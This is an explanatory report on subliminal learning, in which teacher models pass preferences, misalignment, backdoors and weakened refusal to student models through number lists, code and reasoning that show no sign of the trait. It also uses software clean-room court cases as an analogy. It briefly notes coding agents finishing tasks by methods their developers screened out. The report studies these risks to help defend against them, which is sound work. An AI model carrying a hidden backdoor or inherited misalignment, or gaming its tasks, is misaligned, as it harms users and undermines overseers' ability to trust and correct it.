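# Preventing inheritance of unwanted traits when models learn from other models' outputs

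## What can a model inherit from another model's outputs?

Developers increasingly train large language models on text written by other language models, because this passes on skills at low cost. Other traits can also pass on, such as a fondness for owls or a readiness to give harmful advice. Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the text is unrelated to the trait, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on their paper in *Nature*. Researchers call this effect subliminal learning. Developers therefore face the problem of passing on skills without also passing on unwanted traits.

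### Training, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, which turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* divides training into three stages. Pretraining on a huge body of general text teaches the model language, broad reasoning and knowledge of the world. Mid-training adds knowledge of a domain such as code or medicine, and post-training draws out particular behaviour, such as following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and the pretrained model it starts from is called the base model.

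Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a great deal of memory when the model is large. Many researchers instead use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a single matrix of weights the formula is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is the frozen matrix, with d rows and d̃ columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d̃ columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or d̃, and the developer chooses the constant α to scale the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while at rank 8, B and A have 65,536 in total, 1/256 as many. B starts as all zeros, so when training begins, W equals W₀ and the model is identical to the base model. Training can then change the matrix in at most r independent directions.

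Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the number of trainable weights in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10,000. In most post-training, this reduction has little effect on performance. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and falls behind when a dataset exceeds what the correction can store. Much of the evidence on subliminal learning comes from models trained with LoRA, and the choice of rank affects what a model inherits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their openly available models.

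### Distillation and synthetic data

When one model is trained on another's outputs, the model that produces the data is the teacher and the model trained on it is the student. Synthetic data is training data written by a model. Distillation means training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as the special case of synthetic data in which the teacher is a stronger model whose capability the developer wants to transfer.

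A student can imitate either the teacher's text or its probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "My favourite animal is the", and the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 40%, "dog" 35% and "cat" 25%. In distillation on sampled text the teacher draws one word, perhaps "dog", and the student trains on a sentence that ends in "dog". In distillation on token probabilities the student receives all three numbers. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes the probabilities as a richer signal for this reason. The usual training loss averages, over the L positions in a text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions:

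loss = (1/L) Σₖ KL(teacherₖ ‖ studentₖ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to tokens that have a high probability under the teacher.

The two methods are more similar than they seem. A thousand samples from the teacher above would contain about 400 owls. Thinking Machines Lab points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. The text is a noisy copy of the probabilities, so a slant in the probabilities can reach a student that sees only text, given enough of it.

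Methods differ in who writes the text the student learns from. The teacher may write all of it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher only scores each token. Other developers run the teacher over an existing corpus. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a student, Lightning, that learned from the teacher's scores for its 128 most likely tokens at each position in a trillion tokens of training data, or about 128 trillion scores in total. Someone who checked that text for signs of an unwanted trait would miss the teacher's influence, which was in the scores.

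### Why developers train on model outputs

The most obvious reason to train a model on another model's outputs is that it takes less compute. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six smaller models that learned first from larger models' written responses, then from the larger models' token probabilities on text the smaller models generated themselves (on-policy distillation). Thinking Machines Lab cites the report's comparison of this method with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. From a starting score of 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. Distillation provides feedback on every token rather than one reward per attempt. The saving depends on a strong teacher model already being available.

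Teacher models also supply intermediate reasoning steps, which people rarely write down at length. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) reports that developers of smaller open models routinely fine-tune on reasoning traces from frontier models. Companies that make reasoning models typically hide the traces from users because they are valuable, but some outsiders try to extract them anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes such covert extraction from authorised distillation in its brief *Adversarial Distillation*. Authorised distillation happens within a company or under a permissive licence.

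*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes developers using synthetic text to supplement a steadily shrinking supply of human text. The shortage is acute in some languages. NVIDIA generated about 2.83 trillion tokens to make up for scarce natural text in 22 Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents. It used only a small part of them for its own model, and the rest is for other developers to train on. For twelve of the languages, Google's Gemma 4 translated the documents, graded the translations and rewrote the poor ones. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* acknowledges that a model judging its own translations may favour them.

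A student model may now have many teachers, from several companies and countries. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from NVIDIA, lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as a source of mathematical reasoning, MiniMax and GLM models as teachers for web search, and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent in about 370,000 computer-terminal conversations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training one student on the complete token probabilities of more than ten specialised teachers. Openly documented research models also learn from other models' outputs. *Olmo 3* (2025) relied on synthetic examples with long thinking traces, and its successor, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), used GPT-4.1 to write the reasoning for part of its tool-use data.

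Developers keep track of where such data came from, at least for legal purposes. NVIDIA cut a public set of more than 97,000 research sessions to about 21,700 by removing those without clearance for commercial use. *EngGPT2* (2026) records that its developers trained on an NVIDIA dataset written partly by Qwen and DeepSeek models, and that anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset takes on obligations under the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. Licence obligations can therefore pass with the data through two companies, but no licence records whether a tendency of the original teacher passes with it too.

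### Traits and how they pass

A trait is a lasting tendency in a model's behaviour, and the traits of concern here are those a developer would not have chosen to copy. Distillation can transfer some of a teacher's traits without others. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a distilled model can keep strong coding skills while learning little or nothing of its source's safety training.

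The most serious trait a model could inherit is a misaligned disposition, a general tendency to act against the intentions of the people who build or use it. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned in matters unrelated to code. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a case of narrow training with broad effects. If such a model then serves as a teacher, a student might acquire its disposition.

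Most experiments use a milder trait, a hidden preference. Researchers give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, such as "You love owls." A student that acquires the preference names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in everyday answers. Researchers favour this harmless trait because they can count how often it appears, but tests can still miss it. Feng and colleagues found that many students, when asked for their favourite animal in one word, answered "Qwen", the name of the underlying model, yet still mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to ordinary requests.

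A backdoor is even harder to find, because the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Xie and Hu give the example of an image classifier that an attacker has trained to read a stop sign as a speed limit. In one set of language-model experiments, the teachers in *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) produced the planted response at least 99% of the time when the trigger was present and at most 0.5% of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the trigger and sent 1,000 ordinary prompts would see the response at most five times on average.

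Any of these traits could in principle reach a student by an overt or a covert route. Transmission is overt when the training examples display the trait. If the owl-loving teacher writes short stories for a student to train on, some will feature owls, and a content filter (a rule or model that reads each example and discards the objectionable ones) can remove them. Developers already filter in this way. The agents that generated software repairs for Nemotron 3 Ultra often finished a task by methods that NVIDIA did not want its model to learn, so the company screened each session for visible signs such as forbidden commands and endless cycling between edits and tests. Such a filter can fail through carelessness or bad rules, but overt traits do appear in the data, where a filter can detect them.

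Transmission is covert when the examples do not display the trait. Suppose the same teacher is asked to continue the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 and answers 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. The filter for owls correctly passes this example because it contains no owls, and so does a stricter filter that allows only numbers in the right format. Yet a student from the same base model often comes to prefer owls after training on enough such lists, as Feng and colleagues describe. Adding forbidden words to the filter would not help, because it checks what each example means, and the lists have no meaning related to owls.

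Whether an influence counts as overt or covert depends on the reader's ability to detect the trait. Feng and colleagues call an influence covert when a human reader or a language model acting as judge finds little or no trace of the trait in the data. A more perceptive judge might find a trace that an earlier one missed, and the influence would then count as overt. When a filter finds nothing, a developer therefore cannot tell from that result alone whether the trait is absent or the filter failed to detect it.

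Software engineers have long guarded against unwanted inheritance without relying on spotting it in the finished product. In a clean room, one team studies an existing program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team that has never seen the program then writes a new one from the specification. If the two programs turn out alike, the separation is evidence that the second team did not copy.

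Applied to language models, the idea would shift attention from what the training data contains to which model produced it and what that model had been exposed to. The owl example already has some separation, because the student never receives the instruction to love owls, but this is not enough. Could stricter limits on what each model is exposed to keep a trait out of the student?

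## How do clean rooms work, and what did courts accept?

Clean rooms became well known in the early 1980s, when rival manufacturers wanted to build computers that could run software written for the IBM PC. Much of that software depended on the PC's BIOS (basic input/output system), about eight kilobytes of code that started the machine and gave programs access to the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM claimed copyright in the BIOS, so competitors needed one that behaved the same way without copying the code. Corona Data Systems and Eagle Computer had to rewrite theirs after IBM accused them of infringement. Phoenix Technologies used a clean room, and in July 1984 it announced that it would license the resulting BIOS to other manufacturers.

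### The procedure

The first of Phoenix's two groups described what IBM's code did, as completely as it could, without quoting any of it. The group wrote a functional specification, which states what a program must do but not how to do it. For example, one entry might say that when a program asks for the next key press, the BIOS must wait for one, then put the character's code in one named processor register and the key's number in another. The specification has to include the choice of registers because existing programs look for the results there. It should omit IBM's sequence of instructions for fetching the key, along with the names and comments IBM's programmers chose.

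In a typical clean room, a lawyer then reviews the specification and removes any protected expression, meaning wording or code that belongs to the original authors. This review matters because the specification is the only thing that passes from the first group to the second. If someone in the first group pasted a routine from the original program into it, the second group would reproduce that routine without knowing it was protected, despite the separation.

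IBM had printed its BIOS code in a technical manual that many PC programmers owned, so Phoenix could not assume that its second group had never seen it. Phoenix therefore emphasized that its programmer had worked with the TMS9900, a Texas Instruments processor, and had no experience with the Intel processors for which IBM's BIOS was written.

Both groups keep records throughout, since the company may have to prove years later who knew what. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Use of Clean Rooms* (2025), guidance from an American legal research institute, describes how companies now organise this. It mainly covers trade secrets, but the procedure is much the same. A written protocol identifies the protected information, the developers on the "clean team", and the people who have been exposed, some of whom may form a "dirty team". A manager who understands the dispute decides whom to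 admit. A monitor can screen what reaches the developers, and participants may sign a statement agreeing to follow the rules. If a company cannot do without an employee who has seen the protected material, the guidance suggests extra safeguards rather than ruling the project out.

Owens (1993) wrote in *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?* that companies use clean rooms to make copying harder for a plaintiff to prove.

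### How courts infer copying

Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. In a program, the expression includes the instructions and their arrangement, while the method they carry out is an idea. To win an infringement case, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and prove that the defendant copied protected expression.

Plaintiffs rarely have a witness or a confession, so American courts let them prove copying indirectly. The plaintiff shows that the defendant had access to the original, meaning an opportunity to view or copy it, and that the two works are substantially similar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, divided similarity into two tests. The "extrinsic" test compares the ideas of the two works by objective criteria, and the "intrinsic" test is whether an ordinary reasonable person would find their expression similar. For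 software, that person is a programmer, as Judge Rader explained in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (1992).

A defendant in a copyright case can argue independent creation, meaning that they made the work themselves without copying. If that is true, the defence succeeds however similar the works are. In 1936 Judge Learned Hand gave the example of a man who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and by some magic composed it anew. The man would be an author, and Keats would have no claim against him. Patents work differently, as the end of this section explains.

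A clean room supplies evidence of how a program was developed. In Data East v. Epyx, a dispute over two karate video games, the trial court had no such evidence, and no direct proof that the developer of the second game had seen the first game's code. It presumed access anyway, because the arcade version of the first game was widely available and a developer could easily have bought one and extracted the program. *Current Cases* (Brock and colleagues, 1989), a law journal's notes on recent rulings, reports that evidence of independent creation could have countered this presumption, but the developer offered none. The defendant won on appeal for another reason. The appeals court found that the fifteen listed features the games shared, including the referee, the somersaults and the 30-second countdown, followed from the idea of a karate game, were standard in treating it, or reflected the limits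 of home computers.

Preventing access to the original work is not always enough. *Current Cases* notes that when two works are strikingly similar, a court may infer copying even if the plaintiff cannot prove access. A company whose program matched its rival's line for line would therefore have trouble persuading a judge that its clean room had worked.

How much a similarity proves depends on how likely it would be without copying. In the language of probability, its strength as evidence is the ratio

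P(similarity | copying) / P(similarity | independent work)

This ratio describes courts' reasoning well, although they do not calculate it. If two programs add up a column of figures in a simple loop, the ratio is close to 1, because almost any programmer would write the loop that way. The ratio is large if both programs contain the same mistake in the same place.

The court decided E.F. Johnson v. Uniden, a 1985 case about mobile radios, on the evidence of shared mistakes. Uniden wanted its radios to work with Johnson's system, so its engineers extracted Johnson's code and analysed it. Owens reports that the court did not object to the analysis, which was standard industry practice. Johnson would have had no claim if Uniden had learned the general outline of the program and written its own detailed code. But Uniden's program reproduced Johnson's errors and several instructions that served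 no purpose, and the court took these as strong proof of copying. Owens advised software companies to hide useless instructions in their code, disguised as useful ones, because a rival who copied the program would probably copy them too.

Sometimes a program must contain a feature because no other design would work. Lawyers say that idea and expression then merge, and the owner cannot use copyright to stop others from using the feature. A defendant who makes this argument must show that the function dictated the feature. In NEC v. Intel, the defence used a clean room to show this.

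### NEC v. Intel

Microcode is the stored program that directs the smaller steps a processor takes to carry out each instruction. Intel's 8086 processor had 512 lines of microcode, as did the 8088, the cheaper variant that IBM chose for the PC. The Japanese company NEC made its own versions of both, and in 1982 Intel accused it of copying the microcode bit for bit. In February 1983, NEC agreed to pay for a licence, according to the *Los Angeles Times* in *Intel vs. NEC* (1988).

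NEC then designed new processors, the V20 and V30, with its own microcode, and paid Intel no royalties on them. They ran the same programs as Intel's chips, but faster. The V20 fitted the same socket as the 8088, so the owner of an IBM PC could swap one for the other. *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023), a history of the case in the newsletter *The Chip Letter*, recounts that Intel began warning NEC's potential customers that they might face lawsuits. In December 1984 NEC asked a federal court in California to declare that it had not infringed Intel's copyright, and Intel counterclaimed.

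NEC could not deny having had access to Intel's microcode, because its 1983 licence had provided it and Hiroaki Kaneko, the principal author of NEC's new microcode, had earlier extracted and studied Intel's version. The case therefore depended on how similar the two microcodes were. NEC's had 1,024 lines of 29 bits, and Intel's had 512 lines of 21 bits. But 472 of NEC's lines did jobs that were not in dispute, such as running programs for the older 8080 processor, which left 552 for the court to compare with Intel's.

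Intel offered several signs of copying. It argued that Kaneko lacked the experience to write such a complicated program so quickly and with so few notes. Some errors in Intel's microcode had counterparts in NEC's. The V20 and V30 had better hardware, including a second internal channel for moving data, yet Kaneko's microcode made little use of it, as one might expect if he had adapted a program written for a simpler chip. Intel also considered some sequences, including the routine that resets the processor, too similar to be coincidence. NEC replied that the hardware and the need for compatibility left its programmer few choices.

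NEC's lawyers arranged for a clean-room version of the microcode after the first trial ended in July 1986, because they saw a strong risk that the company would lose and have to withdraw its chips. One engineer would study Intel's processors and write a specification, and a second would write new microcode from it, with a firewall between the two. The second engineer, Gary Davidian, had written microcode for Data General's minicomputers and had never been exposed to Intel's designs. He worked at home in California with specifications of the NEC processors, a software emulator of them, and a series of tests his microcode had to pass. NEC gave him six months and a bonus for every day he finished early, and Babbage reports that he finished in 15 days.

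Accounts differ on what the new microcode was for. Babbage describes it as a fallback product that NEC could sell if the court banned the original. *Current Cases* describes it as a test of whether an engineer working independently under similar constraints would write similar code. NEC may well have wanted it for both purposes. NEC told the court about Davidian's results just before the first judge, William Ingram, issued partial findings in September 1986. Ingram later withdrew from the case because he owned $80 worth of Intel stock through an investment club. His successor, William Gray, heard the case again, this time with Davidian as a witness.

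Davidian's version was useful to NEC because NEC had to prove that its chip's similarities to Intel's were unavoidable. According to the first judge's findings in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (U.S. District Court, N.D. Cal., 1986), Intel made no claim over NEC's use of the 8086's instruction set, the list of commands that the processor can carry out. NEC was free to build a chip that carried out the same commands, and could defend any similarity that this task made unavoidable. In *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.*, Judge Gray (1989) rejected NEC's argument that such constraints should prevent Intel from holding a copyright at all. He held that they mattered only to infringement and that the alleged infringer had to prove them.

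Davidian had never seen Intel's microcode, so any similarity between his version and Intel's must have had a cause other than copying. His version served as a control, like the control student in a test of whether a teacher model has passed on a trait. It resembled both Intel's microcode and NEC's, mostly in the short, simple routines, where a programmer has the fewest choices. One sequence, ESCAPE, was identical in the NEC and clean-room versions. Intel's own expert, the computer scientist David Patterson, acknowledged in his notes that short routines would inevitably be similar and that meaningful evidence of copying would have to come from the longer ones.

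Gray ruled in February 1989 that NEC had not infringed. None of NEC's routines was identical to Intel's, and he found that the microcode as a whole was not substantially similar. He called the clean-room microcode "compelling evidence" that the similarities resulted from constraints. Any copyright Intel had in the shorter routines protected them only against virtually identical copying.

Davidian finished in 15 days without access to Intel's microcode, so Kaneko's speed, which Intel argued was suspicious, does not by itself imply copying. The comparison is imperfect because Davidian was a specialist, and Intel's complaint was partly that Kaneko was not.

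The clean room had weaknesses as an experiment. It relied on one engineer, Davidian, whose choices might not have been typical. He regularly sent questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo while he worked, and an answer from someone who knew Intel's microcode could have steered him towards it. The two sides also disagreed about the result. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported from the trial that NEC considered the new microcode very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

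The experiment also could not establish how Kaneko had worked. He might have copied a short routine from Intel that he would have had to write the same way anyway. Davidian's version could not rule that out, but it did not have to, because Intel could not claim ownership of a feature that the function dictated. The court therefore accepted a clean-room program as evidence about a different program, whose author had seen the original.

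At the time, Tech Monitor read the ruling differently, concluding that makers of compatible chips would probably need to show that their engineers had no access to the original code. That would have been prudent, but NEC had admitted access and still won. *NEC v. Intel* (Elkins, 1990) guided lawyers in using clean-room procedures as evidence, which is closer to what Gray accepted.

The ruling is famous but has limited authority. It came from a trial court, so other courts did not have to follow it, and NEC would have won without the clean room. Gray also found that Intel had forfeited its copyright, because about 2,984,000 chips, or 10.6% of the total, had shipped without the copyright notice that the law then required. Outside lawyers saw his holding that copyright can protect microcode as the bigger news. That holding led Intel to claim a victory too, according to the *Los Angeles Times*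 report *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*.

### Repairing a contaminated program

Davidian started from a specification, but in Computer Associates v. Altai, decided on appeal in 1992, Altai had to repair a product that already contained a competitor's code. Computer Associates sold a program for scheduling jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests into a form each of several operating systems could handle. Altai hired Claude Arney, a programmer from Computer Associates, who brought ADAPTER's source code with him and used it to write a similar component, OSCAR. About 30% of OSCAR 3.4 came from ADAPTER. Altai's president learned of this only when Computer Associates sued in 1988.

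Altai's president learned from Arney which sections he had copied from ADAPTER, but did not look at its code himself. He locked away Arney's copy of the code and assigned the rewrite to eight programmers who had not worked on OSCAR 3.4, and Arney took no part. The programmers received a description of the operating-system services that the component had to provide, and they replaced the copied sections while keeping as much of the rest as they legitimately could. The rewrite took about six months and produced OSCAR 3.5.

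Altai had to pay $364,444 for the contaminated version. To judge the rewrite, the appeals court set out a three-step test, now known as abstraction, filtration and comparison. The court first describes the original program at several levels of generality, from individual instructions through modules up to its overall purpose. At each level it then filters out whatever copyright does not protect. Rader lists the unprotected elements as ideas, expression that an idea makes necessary, public-domain material, material the author did not originate, and expression dictated by outside factors such as the machine's specifications, compatibility and industry demands. Finally, the court compares what remains with the defendant's program and considers how important any copied part is to the original as a whole.

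The trial court found that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. The new code no longer matched ADAPTER's, and most of the remaining similarities were either too simple to protect or required by the programs that OSCAR served. Altai did not need to prove that its separation had worked, because the court assumed for the purpose of analysis that Altai had access to ADAPTER while writing OSCAR 3.5. The separation probably helped Altai avoid infringement, but the court reached its conclusion by examining the program.

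Atari v. Nintendo reached the opposite result a few months later. Nintendo's console contained a chip that blocked any cartridge whose own chip did not send the right signal. The program on these chips was called 10NES. Atari wanted to sell cartridges without accepting Nintendo's licence terms, which limited it to five new games a year. In 1986 its engineers monitored the signals between the chips, then chemically peeled the chips and examined the code under a microscope, but they could not decipher enough of it to replicate the system.

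In early 1988 Atari's lawyer obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari was a defendant in a lawsuit over the program and needed a copy for the case. Atari's engineers used this copy to correct the errors in their transcription of the chip and write their own unlocking program, Rabbit. Rabbit ran on a different processor and was written in a different programming language, so its instructions did not match Nintendo's line by line.

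Despite the programs' differences, Rader wrote that Rabbit's unnecessary instructions suggested copying rather than independent creation. Like 10NES, Rabbit shut down when it received an erroneous message, although it did not need to do so to unlock the console. It also contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from 10NES in 1987. Atari argued that it had included them in case future consoles required them, but the trial court declined to rely on speculation about the future. Nintendo's expert testified that a programmer could generate an unlocking signal in many ways, so Rabbit did not have to resemble 10NES to work.

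The court upheld an order that stopped Atari from using the program until trial, so it ruled only that Nintendo was likely to win. Its reasoning still depended on how Atari got the information. Copying code from chips Atari had lawfully bought, in order to understand them, was fair use, an exception to copyright that permits some copying for purposes such as research, but copying from the source code Atari had obtained by deception was infringement. A specification based on that source code would have had the same problem from the start, no matter what the first team withheld from the second.

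### Copying by the first team

The separation in a clean room protects the second team's work, but the first team usually has to copy the original to study it. A program on a chip consists of ones and zeros. To understand it, an engineer normally loads it into a computer and disassembles it into instructions that a person can read. Both steps make copies. In Sega v. Accolade, Sega argued that such intermediate copies infringed its copyright regardless of what Accolade did afterwards.

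Accolade wanted its games to run on Sega's Genesis console. Its engineers disassembled three Sega games to find out what the console required, then described the requirements in a manual. Other programmers, who had not seen the disassembled code, used the manual to adapt Accolade's games. In April 1992 a trial judge, Barbara Caulfield, nevertheless ruled for Sega, partly on the ground that Accolade could have worked in a clean room instead of disassembling the games.

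Belgard pointed out in *Appeals Court Reverses*, a report for the microprocessor industry, that this made no sense, because a clean room needs a specification and someone had to disassemble the code to write one. Accolade had followed steps similar to a clean room's. The appeals court reversed the judge's decision in August 1992. It held that disassembly is fair use when it is the only way to reach a program's ideas and functional elements and the person has a legitimate reason for seeking them. Sega had not claimed that Accolade's finished games infringed its copyright, so the court did not have to decide whether the separation had kept protected expression out of the games.

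Some of Sega's code passed through the manual into Accolade's games, although Belgard states that the manual contained no trace of it. Owens describes how Accolade's engineers found a short piece of code that a cartridge needed before the console would accept it, and added it to the manual as a standard opening for every game. The code caused the console to display Sega's trademark, so Accolade's games appeared on screen under Sega's name, which customers would have found misleading. Sega sued over this as well. The court still sided with Accolade because rival manufacturers had no other known way to gain access to the console.

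In Sony v. Connectix, there was almost no separation between the people who studied the original code and those who wrote the new program. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, which let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. To make it, the company's engineers needed to know how the PlayStation's BIOS behaved. They tried to keep the two groups apart but failed. The engineers copied Sony's code from the chip, ran it alongside their own unfinished program, and disassembled parts of it when they needed to understand them.

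Sony won at first, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2000. Connectix's finished product contained none of Sony's code. The court held that the copies Connectix made during development were fair use, because its engineers could not otherwise study the parts of the BIOS that copyright did not protect. Sony objected that Connectix had copied the BIOS more often than it needed to. The court replied that the law should not force engineers to choose the less efficient of two methods when both involve copying. Connectix won even though the people who wrote its program had worked directly with Sony's code.

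### What a clean room does not settle

These courts treated a clean room as evidence about copying and did not require one. Connectix won without one, and NEC won even though the author of its program had seen the original. A clean room may also count against the company that relies on it. The Sedona Conference notes that one can refute a claim of independent development by showing that the defendant could not have created the product without the protected information.

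The Sedona Conference says that following its recommendations does not guarantee an effective clean room, and that a company could depart from them and still have one. Whether a clean room withstands a challenge is a question of fact for the judge or jury. They must decide whether the clean team had no exposure, whether the specification was free of protected material, and whether the records are believable. A careful protocol gives them better evidence on each point.

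A clean room does not protect against patent claims. A patent protects a process or method, whereas copyright protects one expression of it, so two programs with no instructions in common can infringe the same patent. The patent owner does not need to prove copying, and independent invention is no defence. If IBM had held a patent on a method that every compatible BIOS had to use, Phoenix's programmer would have infringed it by following the specification correctly, even though he had never seen IBM's code. NEC faced less risk of a patent claim because it and Intel had agreed in 1976 to let each other use their key patents.

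## Do traits pass through data that shows no trace of them?

Experiments on subliminal learning compare two students trained in the same way, one on data from a teacher with a trait and the other, the control, on data from a teacher without it. If only the first student acquires the trait, the data must have carried it, even if nobody can find it there.

### The number-sequence experiment

In Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment, a teacher model passed on its favourite animal through lists of numbers. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the original used.

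The researchers gave each teacher a system prompt saying that it loves a certain animal, thinks about it all the time, and should let this love influence its answers. They then sent it prompts that never mentioned animals, each giving a short list of numbers and asking for up to ten more. Each teacher produced 30,000 answers. The researchers filtered out any that were not correctly formatted lists of numbers and kept 10,000 of the rest. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these lists, without the system prompt. They then asked this student neutral questions about its favourite animal and counted how often it named the teacher's. They trained a control student on lists from a copy of the model that had no system prompt.

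In the original experiment, which used GPT-4.1, the student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control student, according to Nature Asia. The control is necessary because a model with no special training also mentions some animals and trees more often than others.

A simple classifier trained by Van der Weijden and colleagues could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number lists from a control teacher's. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1.00 is perfect. Both teachers favoured numbers with consecutive digits, such as 123 and 678, so this pattern did not reveal the preference.

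A student can pick up a trait from a faint statistical trace in the data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this with Pythia-160M, a very small model, by counting how often the biased teacher began a list with each number and then generating artificial lists from those frequencies alone. Students trained on the artificial lists acquired 40–92% of the preference that the teacher's own lists produced.

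### Code, reasoning and misaligned teachers

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers. In *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, an IBM article based partly on an interview with Cloud, Brodsky reports that traits passed even through examples the researchers had read and judged neutral.

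A student trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. In another version, misaligned teachers wrote mathematical reasoning that looked correct in content and format. Students trained on it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while control students of aligned teachers did not.

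A later paper, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), reports that students of misaligned teachers became more misaligned but did not reach their teachers' rates of misalignment. In the original experiment, one model both wrote the text and supplied the signal that the student learned to imitate. The later paper used separate models for these roles and found that a misaligned teacher supplying the signal could pass on substantial misalignment even when an aligned model had written the text.

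### Where the effect is strong, weak or absent

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the original finding, but their results varied widely across traits and models. The control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while a student of a teacher that loved Trump did so in about 78%. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none.

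Preferences passed less strongly when the researchers replaced the numbers with chess moves. With numbers, the effect grew as they became shorter, for every animal except the panda. The researchers had expected one-digit numbers to carry less of a preference than three-digit numbers, because the teacher has fewer to choose from.

The training sometimes changed other behaviour besides the preference. Qwen students of animal-loving teachers gave a valid answer to the favourite-animal question only about half the time, compared with 99% for the control student. The original Qwen model refused to answer questions about politicians 20–25% of the time, and students of politician-loving teachers refused less often.

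Other groups also report uneven results. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when a system prompt gave the teacher its preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces can pass through numbers in models that process images, but the effect varied widely between models and targets.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, tested whether other kinds of data can carry a preference. They devised seven new tasks for a Qwen teacher that favoured a particular animal. The teacher continued lists of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals in five tasks, reasoned through common-sense questions in the sixth, and summarised news stories in the seventh. The researchers removed references to the animal using fixed rules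 and a second model as judge. They trained students on 10,000 examples per task and compared them with students of a neutral teacher.

Data from every task passed on at least some of the preferences. Lists of names strongly passed on the preference for each of the nine animals tested. With news summaries, students of the teacher that preferred whales named whales in nearly 100% of answers, but a preference for giraffes did not pass on. Students trained on reasoning showed little preference at first, but showed more when the test questions also asked them to reason step by step. A test can therefore miss a trait if it doesn't resemble the training data.

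Whether a trait passes to a student can also depend on how long the student trains. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences for 16 animals passed through number lists. Qwen students never acquired a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. They showed a preference for peacocks after ten passes through the data, but not after two. A developer who finds no sign of a trait after a short training run therefore cannot assume that a longer run would be safe.

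### How much of a trait passes

Most of these experiments compare a student with a control, without measuring how strong the trait was in the teacher. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured the trait in both teacher and student. The trait was a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers could adjust how much it was weakened.

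They did this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it writes. To get the vector, they recorded the activations of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts and took the difference between the two averages. This vector is associated with refusal, and subtracting more of it makes a model refuse less.

The steered teachers then answered harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 1,000. Students trained on these answers, and control students trained on the unsteered teachers' answers to the same prompts. The researchers gave every model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was unsafe. They defined the transfer ratio as

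τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) / (steered teacher's unsafe rate − unsteered teacher's unsafe rate)

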